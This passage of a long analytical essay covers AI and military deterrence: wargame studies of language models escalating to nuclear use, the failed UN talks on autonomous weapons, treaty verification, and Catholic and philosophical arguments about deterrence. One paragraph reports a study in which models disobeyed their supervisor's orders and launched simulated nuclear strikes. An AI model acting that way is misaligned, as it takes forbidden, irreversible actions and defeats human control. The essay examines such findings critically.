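| Elbaum and Panter | 1 | 10 simulations per setting | 0.08 times per country per simulation; none with the calming instruction |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | At least once in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per model, scenario and language | 0 to 100% of runs |
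| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Under 2% of answers on escalation |

The gap between Payne's result (95 per cent) and that of Jensen and colleagues (2 per cent) is smaller than it looks. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision would choose it at least once in almost half of games that long. Differences in the scoring, the opponent and the deadlines could account for much of the remaining gap.

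These five studies don't predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. Their scenarios are artificial, none of them asked human experts to make the same choices, and companies replace models within months. The most useful finding for a military is that the models are inconsistent. An officer who gets a cautious plan might have got a nuclear threat by asking again or in another language. Jensen and colleagues also worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could help normalise them.

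Another danger is that a model might disobey orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes in simulations. A promise of human control would mean little if the software could act without human approval.

### Better warning and more time

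AI could also make nuclear crises safer. If better software cut the false alarms in the earlier example from 1 per cent of quiet days to 0.1 per cent, an alarm would be real about 50 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent. That is still far too uncertain to justify retaliation, but leaders would face a tenth as many false alarms. Software that analyses a warning in one minute instead of five also gives a president four more minutes to think, unless the military uses them to launch sooner.

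Rendall and colleagues are worried about AI overall, but acknowledge that it might reduce the number of wars caused by misperception and help governments monitor arms control agreements. Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap, and software that could search far more images might settle a future argument about Chinese silos. Even missile defence can be stabilising. If Golden Dome could protect American leaders from a sudden strike, they would have less reason to retaliate before they knew what had happened.

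Information that reassures one side can frighten the other. Software that counts mobile launchers to check compliance with a treaty can also find them for an attack. The United States could reduce this problem by tracking launchers only well enough to count them, but Russia and China would have no way to confirm that it was doing so.

Better warning of launches is different, because knowing that a missile has taken off does not help anyone destroy it on the ground. Both sides gain if neither mistakes sunlight for an attack. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, but it never opened.

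## The attempt to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an agreement and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. Most wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia and the United States did not, and the rules of the talks let any one country block a decision.

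### The consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols each restrict a kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiary bombs. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. At their 2021 Review Conference, they agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition.

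In 2023 the parties gave a Group of Governmental Experts three years to write the elements of "an instrument", without deciding what kind. This let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The same year António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

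Even some countries that want a treaty defend the consensus rule. South Africa asked for negotiations but warned against moving them out of the convention, because it includes the major military powers. Those powers could stay out of a treaty that other countries wrote without them.

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, so they exclude targeting software such as Maven as long as people approve the strikes. At separate UN discussions on military AI in 2026, participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, but the Arms Control Association (2026) reported no consensus on any of them.

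### What the draft would ban and regulate

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' working draft, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons whose target parameters a person has set beforehand.

In September 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that a later version of this definition would apply to a weapon based on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between a particular formation that officers have selected and a class of targets from which the weapon makes its own choice. A drone that searches an area for any tank would therefore be covered. A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has locked onto probably would not be, while Russia's V2U, which searches for its own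 targets, probably would.

The December 2025 draft would ban autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Most of this restates the existing laws of war. The draft's measures for human control are more specific. States should limit what types of target a weapon can attack on its own, where, for how long and how many times, and should be able to switch it off in time. An officer could still send a swarm to hunt for an hour, but would have to justify that length of time. However, the draft uses "should" for these measures, so they might remain advice even in a binding treaty with this wording.

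The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The second would limit the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but a weapon that attacks it in the afternoon could kill ordinary passengers.

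### The last day of the September session

The experts had not finished by their deadline of Friday 4 September, so the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run over. Nearly 130 countries approved the text on Saturday, in a report formally dated Friday, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

By then the text was weaker. The *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through the removal of several safeguards in the final hours, including human review of targets selected by AI (summarised in IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary by China's state news agency, adds that the UN had switched off its cameras and outside observers had left. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep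 up with the changes.

| What earlier drafts asked for | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Use only against objects that are military by nature | Missing from the July 2026 draft |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Removed on the last day |
| Attention to ethical concerns | Removed on the last day |
| Human review of targets AI has identified | Removed on the last day |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission | Missing from the final report |
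| Legal review of modified weapons | Missing from the final report |

France listed the last two rows among the gaps it wanted the experts to revisit. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

An army should want predictable and reliable weapons whatever its enemies do, since an unreliable weapon endangers its own troops, so fear of a cheating rival does not explain why anyone would object to them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. But Tan reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days, and that the government had not published a new version by late September. American diplomats may have wanted to avoid committing to provisions that the Pentagon was about to change. This is a guess based on the timing, and it can be checked against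 the revised directive once that is published.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the November Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the two countries blocked the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same result.

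Russia held up the conference on Monday by blocking its agenda. A clear majority then backed the plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had put the plan's main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the treaty's supporters gave up "protocol", first for an instrument with a "presumption" of becoming one and then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text had "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

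The experts will now meet in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide at the end whether the result should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Three days later, Spoljaric told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

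Losing the word "negotiate" was a smaller setback for the treaty's supporters than their anger suggested, because Russia could have joined negotiations and vetoed the treaty in 2028, just as it can veto whatever the experts elaborate. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because the experts can now spend two years on an instrument that contains neither.

### Votes in New York and a summit in Spain

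Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, show that few governments openly oppose the idea of limits. Owuamanam (2026), a Nigerian Jesuit who wants a ban, gives the totals for the two resolutions on autonomous weapons. The other figures, from the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, are for votes in the committee that prepares the Assembly's disarmament resolutions.

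| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 |
| Military AI, committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 |

Another 44 countries abstained on the nuclear command resolution, although several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. The resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a country to accepting a treaty. The United States supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. Israel abstained in 2024 and also voted against it in 2025.

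American support for voluntary rules has weakened too. A series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where both China and the United States endorsed the final statement. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) reports that only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, and that China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not. The declaration was not binding, so a government that objected only to treaties could have signed it. The American decision not to sign makes it harder to believe that the United States prefers voluntary norms, which is how Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes its position in Geneva.

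### The case that existing law is enough

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI. It said that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. These statements come from an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

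The United States praised the agreed definition and the passages on human judgement, then asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It also did not want the report to restrict its industry or require it to share source code or training data.

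These countries are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer already breaks the law. But the law does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets, or how well a commander must understand its software. The American delegation said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the rules are clear enough. Austria argued that without agreed answers, each state would decide these questions for itself.

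Israel has also told the experts over the years that existing law is adequate. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the opponents of a binding treaty in November.

China's position is harder to determine. In September it welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons with all five of a set of features, including being impossible to stop after launch and being able to learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. China could therefore support a ban while the People's Liberation Army kept buying drones that choose their own targets.

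### The case that autonomous weapons save lives

Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States argued this more fully in a 2018 working paper for the experts. It said that better sensors and software could help a weapon hit what its user intended, and that a machine can wait for more information where a frightened soldier would shoot, because it doesn't need to protect its own life.

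This is a good reason to reject a ban on all autonomy. A ship's missile defences protect its crew, and a munition that recognises tanks may do less damage than a barrage of shells. But the Red Cross and the seven states didn't ask for a total ban, and their rules would prohibit weapons that target people or behave unpredictably while allowing a precise anti-tank weapon. No government has published figures showing that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than weapons under human control.

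### The case that rivals would cheat

Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, as saying after the summit in Spain that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government would prefer that everyone accept limits, but fears being the only one to obey them. W. G. Nicholson had the same fear about the Persian railway in 1903.

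Russia, the United States and India did not accuse anyone of planning to cheat when they spoke in September. Governments may be reluctant to say publicly that they expect a rival to break the rules, since the rival could say the same of them. India came closest to a deterrence argument, saying that countries face "different security realities" and that an agreement should take all their concerns into account. It supported long discussions and warned against stigmatising the technology. Russia had argued in a 2024 paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

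A treaty limiting autonomous weapons would be easier to cheat on than a missile treaty. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. A software update that takes minutes can let a drone that used to wait for a pilot's order choose its own targets. Even an inspector with the full code could not reliably predict what a trained model would do in combat, and few armies would hand over code that might show an enemy how to fool the model.

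Some evidence is still physical, such as the missing modems in Russia's later V2Us. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a working communications link, and inspectors could look for one. Inspections would catch a drone with no link, but would not prove that anyone was using the link on the others. The requirement would also forbid the feature that protects a drone from jamming, which is what Russian and Ukrainian engineers most want.

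In 2013 two physicists who support a ban, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed checking strikes instead of weapons. For each attack, the military would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered, and give inspectors a short code calculated from it. Changing the record later would change the code, so the military could keep its records secret until inspectors asked to see some of them, and still prove that it had not altered them. If an army carried out 1,000 strikes and let software choose the target in 50 of them, inspectors who opened 60 records at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50.

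The calculation holds only if the records are honest. An army could leave a strike out of its log, or have an officer approve a list of targets in seconds and record each as a human decision. It could also refuse inspections once a war began, when they would matter most. Random checks would therefore work better against careless use in a small war than against a government determined to cheat in a large one.

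The experts' December draft does not go even this far. It provides for no inspectors and relies on each state to investigate its own forces, so it would share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. Other proposals aim to build confidence without proving compliance, for example by having states share information about their military AI research.

The critics are therefore right that a government could probably break a ban without anyone proving it. How much it would gain from doing so is less clear. Advantages in drone software have not lasted long in Ukraine, so a country that had kept to the rules could catch up fairly quickly if it owned similar drones. That makes restraint less dangerous in peacetime, but it also means a limit might last only until one side began losing a war.

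### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the parties to the convention on conventional weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing such lasers, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale that year. Owuamanam cites this as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. The ban has largely held without inspections.

The ban on blinding lasers also required armies to give up very little. The weapons had limited military value, their victims would come home as permanent reminders of the war, and armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and destroy equipment. Drones that find their own targets are much more useful, especially when their radio links are jammed. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles the laser ban most closely, since it would not cover the more valuable anti-tank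 and anti-aircraft weapons.

Landmines are a closer match for autonomous weapons. A mine kills or injures people without a human deciding to hit them, and armies already had millions of mines when campaigners began asking for a ban. Consensus talks under the convention produced only new restrictions in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty without the others, which they finished in 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China, India and the United States did not join.

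Most members kept to the treaty for a quarter of a century. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never accepted the ban and had laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine. The five governments said they needed mines to help stop an invasion. This is deterrence by denial, and their fear was reasonable. But Norway stayed in, so bordering Russia was not enough by itself to make a country leave. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although a member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

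The countries left openly because a rival outside the treaty was using the weapon, not because of secret cheating. Løvold and other campaigners now suggest the same route for autonomous weapons, and a treaty reached that way could lose members for the same reason. Support would probably be wide enough. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. By the middle of the November conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Such a treaty could make the weapons disreputable and slow their spread, but it would be weakest in the countries that most feared an attack by a state that had not signed.

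### What the public will support

Campaigners often cite polls showing that people dislike autonomous weapons. In one that Ipsos published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents in 28 countries opposed their use. Michael Horowitz suspected that such answers depended on asking about the weapons in isolation. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments in which he gave groups of Americans different information before asking for their views.

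People who learned that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. Support for using the weapons also rose when they would protect American troops. Horowitz later worked at the Pentagon, where he helped revise Directive 3000.09.

The experiment suggests that a government can win support for these weapons by describing what a rival is building, whether or not the description is accurate. Kennedy did this with missiles in 1960. But the 2016 respondents were reacting to a technology few of them had seen, and people may respond differently to a public debate than to a few sentences in a survey.

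A later experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, published in *Security Studies*, also found that American opinion could shift. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than systems under human control. The experiment did not repeat Horowitz's test of how opinion changes when rivals arm. Together the two experiments suggest that public opposition is a weaker barrier than the polls imply, and that an accident that killed the wrong people could strengthen that opposition.

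## The moral argument over deterrence, from nuclear weapons to AI

The diplomats in Geneva argued mostly about wording, but their dispute reflects an older one over whether a government may keep the peace by preparing to kill on a large scale, and whether AI changes the answer. *The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, defends superior force. Karp is Palantir's chief executive and Zamiska its head of corporate affairs, so their company sells what they recommend. Pope Leo XIV takes the opposite side in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), the first encyclical to deal at length with AI. An encyclical is one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching.

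In *Inteligencia artificial*, a column for the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, Garnier sees the disagreement as being about whether AI should serve human dignity or technological supremacy. Karp and Zamiska would reject that choice because they think American supremacy keeps people safe.

### The case for superior force

Karp and Zamiska put their argument most briefly in extracts for The Free Press and Semafor, two American online publications. It goes roughly like this:

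1. America's adversaries will develop AI weapons whether or not the United States does.
2. These weapons will decide future wars, and they will deter war in this century as the atomic bomb did in the last.
3. American military superiority has helped prevent a war between great powers since 1945.
4. Lasting peace often depends on a credible threat of war.
5. The United States and its allies should therefore begin "a new Manhattan Project" to stay ahead, and American software engineers have a duty to help.

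There is good evidence that rivals are building such weapons. China's armed forces buy AI from many suppliers, and Russia has fielded a drone that probably chooses its own targets. It is less clear that they would have built them "whether or not we do". Chinese strategists studied American plans for military robotics as a guide to where war was heading, so American restraint might at least have slowed China down.

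The historical claim is weaker. American superiority did not stop China from sending its army against American troops in Korea in 1950, when China had no nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American nuclear arsenal, and the superpowers still did not fight. This suggests that each side needs enough force to make an attack foolish, which is a different aim from staying ahead. Karp and Zamiska could answer that America's wealth and technology mattered more than its missile count, but that claim is much harder to test.

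In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. Many of the reactions in DW's *Palantir* (2026) condemned the company's politics without discussing deterrence. The political scientist Daniel Drezner was more specific in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*. He mostly accepted that American power had made a long peace possible, but he thought "everyone's doing it" was a poor reason to build a weapon and rejected the company's claim that the atomic age is ending.

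Drezner is right about the atomic age. According to Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), Karp and Zamiska expect targeting systems, robots and swarms of drones to deter great-power war more than nuclear weapons do. But a nuclear power losing a drone war could still destroy its enemy's cities. Advantages in drone technology have also been short-lived in Ukraine, whereas in more than seventy years nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

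The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is also an awkward model. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued without the fear of a rival that had started it. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

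Fortune (2026) interprets Palantir's statement that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" as a reply to employees who object to military work. Karp and Zamiska believe that these engineers enjoy the army's protection without sharing its burdens. That is a fair complaint about people who look down on soldiers, but an engineer can owe a country taxes and even military service without owing it help with every weapon. The argument that someone else will do the work anyway would excuse almost any job.

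Palantir's summary also proposes universal national service, so that the country fights only if everyone shares the risk. The proposal assumes that people accept wars too easily when others die in them, and Leo worries about drones for the same reason.

### The case against relying on force

Leo discusses war in paragraphs 188 to 208 of the encyclical. The passages quoted by Crux, a Catholic news site, and by the American bishops form an argument:

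1. Every person has a dignity that others must respect, and force always has disastrous consequences for civilians.
2. Governments increasingly treat war as normal, and the arms trade, which profits from conflict, has become an "autonomous driving force behind military decisions".
3. The belief that security requires nuclear deterrence is wrong and has led to a new arms race.
4. Dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness resolve conflicts better than force does.
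5. Judging whether to kill takes conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person, so calculation alone cannot do it.
6. Governments should therefore use force only as a last resort in self-defence, never leave lethal or other irreversible decisions to machines, and agree on limits to the arms race.

*Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a briefing from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, lists Pope Leo's three requirements for military AI. A clear chain of responsibility must lead to a person, lethal force must stay under "self-aware, responsible human control", and countries must build a shared framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians.

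Leo says that AI must be "disarmed". Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, explains that he wants to free it from competition for military or commercial dominance, not reject the technology. Maryann Cusimano Love teaches international relations at the Catholic University of America and advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, so she is a sympathetic reader. Leo accepts that AI might help protect civilians, but he wants governments to stop treating AI as a race, whereas Karp and Zamiska want the United States to win it.

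His claim about the arms trade is partly right. Palantir and Anduril influence what the Pentagon buys, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of Europe's new spending.

Whether diplomacy works better than force depends on the conflict. Cusimano Love lists the successes Leo has in mind, including the rebuilding of Europe after 1945, the creation of the United Nations and the campaign against apartheid. These show that patient work can produce a lasting peace between former enemies, but they are weaker evidence about how to stop an invasion, since the rebuilding of Europe began only after the Allies had defeated Germany by force.

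Better evidence about deterrence or diplomacy could change these parts of the argument, but not Leo's rule on lethal decisions, which would forbid even a machine that never made a mistake from deciding to kill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, objected to autonomous weapons because current models are unreliable.

The rule would probably allow a Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has chosen, and a ship's defences against unmanned missiles. It would forbid Russia's V2U drone if, as seems likely, the V2U chooses its own targets. Targeting software is harder to judge. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds is formally responsible, but Leo also asks for time to evaluate each decision seriously, and by that standard the approval would not count as human control.

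### Is just war theory outdated?

Just war theory sets conditions for when war is permissible. *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) summarises a version in which a proper authority may fight in defence against grave and certain aggression, but only if it has tried peaceful alternatives, has serious prospects of success and avoids causing greater evils than it prevents. A second set of rules covers conduct during the war, including the protection of civilians.

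In paragraph 192 Leo calls the theory "outdated" and complains that people have used it to justify any kind of war, though he still accepts a right to "self-defense in the strictest sense". Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, had recently used it to defend the war with Iran. America, a Jesuit magazine, objected that Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had mentioned the theory without considering its principles.

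Leo's critics reply that people should apply a misused rule properly instead of throwing it away. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, points out that Christians judged the Iran strikes by asking whether diplomacy was still possible, whether the president had the authority to act and whether the civilian deaths were proportionate. It argues that without such criteria, people lose the vocabulary for holding a government to account. This is persuasive because a government can also abuse a claim of self-defence, and people can expose that abuse only by applying further conditions.

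Others object that Leo has broken with his own tradition. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* (2026) finds it ironic that a pope from the Augustinian order would set aside a theory that began with St Augustine. But Leo was not the first pope to question the theory. Providence's *Contra Pope Leo in Magnifica Humanitas, Just War Theory Is Not Outdated* (2026) quotes a note in which Pope Francis wrote that "we no longer uphold" Augustine's concept of just war. Lawler's *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'* (2026) adds that Pius XII said in 1948 that the theory of war as a suitable way to settle international conflicts was out of date. Pius was rejecting war as a tool of policy, which leaves room for a theory of defence.

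Cusimano Love denies that Leo has overturned the just war tradition. She counts 67 mentions of peace in the encyclical and one of just war, and expects him to restore Augustine's emphasis on peace without abandoning the theory. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* argues that Leo himself uses just war criteria to analyse new technology, and says the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser agree.

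They are probably right about the substance. A pope who allows force only in self-defence, as a last resort and with protection for civilians has kept most of just war theory, even if he has dropped the name. The name still matters because politicians quote it, and Leo's wording gave his critics good reason to think he was discarding more than that. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, observes that America's wars rarely meet the theory's standards. A strict reading of just war would therefore condemn many of the same wars as Leo's narrow right of self-defence.

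### From conditional acceptance to condemnation

The Catholic Church has changed its teaching on nuclear deterrence more clearly than its teaching on just war. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops, condemned any act of war aimed at indiscriminately destroying whole cities. It did not settle whether a government could threaten such destruction to prevent it.

Pope John Paul II gave a cautious answer in a message to the United Nations in June 1982. He said that deterrence based on a balance of forces could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, but not as an end in itself. The following May the American bishops developed this position in a letter called *The Challenge of Peace*. They accepted deterrence on strict conditions:

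- Nuclear weapons should exist only to stop others from using theirs.
- The United States should seek enough weapons to deter, and not superiority.
- The government should judge each new weapon by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

The bishops opposed missiles that were vulnerable to attack and could also destroy the other side's missiles, because such weapons are most useful in a first strike. They noted that some experts put the ten-warhead MX in this group. Their moral reasoning led them to the same worry about first-strike incentives that strategists had about multiple warheads.

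The bishops also ruled out any intention to kill innocent people. The Reagan administration assured them that it did not target Soviet civilians as such, but the bishops learned that American planners had identified about 60 military targets in Moscow alone. Attacking all of them would have destroyed the city, whatever the planners intended.

The 1983 letter allowed governments to keep nuclear weapons while they worked to get rid of them. The arsenals shrank greatly after the Cold War, but no nuclear power set a date for giving up its last weapons. In 2014 the Vatican argued at a conference in Vienna that deterrence had become a permanent policy. Francis went further in November 2017, condemning the "very possession" of nuclear weapons, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possessing them immoral.

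Cusimano Love sees no difference between Francis and Leo on this subject. But she quotes a sentence from Leo's encyclical, about the "widespread yet erroneous belief" that nuclear deterrence is indispensable to security, that is milder than Francis's condemnation. Someone could accept Leo's sentence and still think that deterrence has sometimes prevented war.

She also considers the bishops' letter obsolete because encyclicals rank above it. Rank does not settle much here, since a pope was the first to accept deterrence conditionally, and Francis made his clearest statements on possession in speeches rather than encyclicals. The failure of the condition better explains the change. Anyone who accepted deterrence in 1983 only as a stage toward disarmament has less reason to accept it now that New START has expired and the nuclear powers are improving their arsenals.

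### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Philosophers were debating the same problem as the bishops at the time. Most people agree that destroying a city full of civilians in revenge would be wrong. It is much harder to say whether a government may threaten to do so if the threat keeps everyone alive.

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka stated the difficulty precisely in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978). He imagined a government that could probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack, but only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. Suppose that without the threat there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills 50 million. With the threat, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but retaliation would kill another 50 million. The threat reduces the expected number of deaths from 5 million to 1 million, so the government seems right to make it. But if the attack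 comes anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would raise the number of deaths from 50 million to 100 million.

Kavka drew three conclusions from cases like this. It can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. A rational and good person may be unable to form the intention, because she knows she would have no good reason to carry it out. She might then have a moral reason to make herself a worse person, for example by becoming more vengeful, so that her threat would be sincere.

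We normally condemn an intention because of the act it leads to. A plan to commit robbery, for example, is bad because it makes a robbery likely. Kavka thought a deterrent intention was different, because its purpose is to prevent the situation in which anyone would act on it.

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, three Catholic philosophers, rejected this exception in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that Western governments were threatening to kill civilians, that a serious threat includes a willingness to carry it out, and that it is always wrong to be willing to kill the innocent, even conditionally. A kidnapper who has decided to shoot his hostages if the police come in has already made a murderous choice, even if the police stay outside. They concluded that the West had to give up its nuclear deterrent whether or not the Soviet Union did the same,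 and accepted that this could lead to Soviet domination.

One reply is that the government might be bluffing. Each new British prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Officials destroy the letter unread when the prime minister leaves office, so a prime minister could secretly order the crews not to retaliate, and the deterrent would work just as well. But the crews do not know what the letter says, so even if the prime minister is bluffing, many other people must be ready to fire and willing to kill.

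Another reply is to aim only at military targets, so that civilian deaths are a side effect of the plan rather than its purpose. But this might change little, as the 60 targets in Moscow show. Even someone who accepts the distinction has to ask whether destroying a barracks justifies killing everyone who lives around it.

Michael Walzer took a position between the two in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He agreed that the nuclear threat was immoral but thought governments might have to make it. He argued that leaders may break rules that otherwise bind them in a "supreme emergency", when their community faces an imminent danger as extreme as Nazi conquest. He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while it had no other way to resist, but not after the danger had passed.

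Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. This is the weakness of his argument, because an exception that lasts for eighty years has become the rule, and any frightened government can claim it. He also thought governments must keep looking for another way to prevent war. The American bishops set a similar condition, but governments could satisfy both for decades just by saying that the time was not right.

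Anyone who judges actions only by their consequences will probably side with Kavka, provided that the threat lowers the risk. The argument of Finnis and his colleagues is more consistent than Walzer's, but a government that followed it would have to accept the possible conquest of its people for a principle many of them do not share.

### Weapons that armies buy to use

Defenders of nuclear weapons can argue that governments threaten to use them so that they never have to, and no government has used one in war since 1945. This defence does not cover most AI-enabled weapons, which armies have already used for thousands of strikes in Ukraine and Iran. A government that buys such weapons has to justify the strikes it carries out with them, in addition to citing the attacks it hopes to prevent.

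A defender may rightly sink an invasion fleet, so it may also threaten to do so. Kavka's paradox does not arise because the threat and the act are both permissible, and Finnis and his colleagues would have no reason to object to the threat itself. In this respect, the moral case for using drones to defend Taiwan is better than the case for aiming missiles at cities, as long as the drones can distinguish troopships from fishing boats.

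But a government can also use drones and targeting software bought to deter China in a war of choice, whereas it could hardly fire a nuclear missile at a small country without causing a catastrophe. Leo warns that AI makes violence quicker and more impersonal, and so lowers the threshold for resorting to it. Erik Lin-Greenberg's view supports part of this warning. He thinks drones bring more confrontations but make them easier to contain.

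The nuclear paradox applies fully to automated retaliation. A leader who doubted that she could bring herself to retaliate might let a machine do it, which would make the threat credible without making her more vengeful. But whoever switches the machine on has already chosen to kill innocent people if an attack occurs, and nobody could later relent or notice that the warning was false. Leo's ban on leaving irreversible decisions to machines is most convincing here, because a person such as Stanislav Petrov can doubt an alarm that an automatic system would act on.

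### A test of net risk

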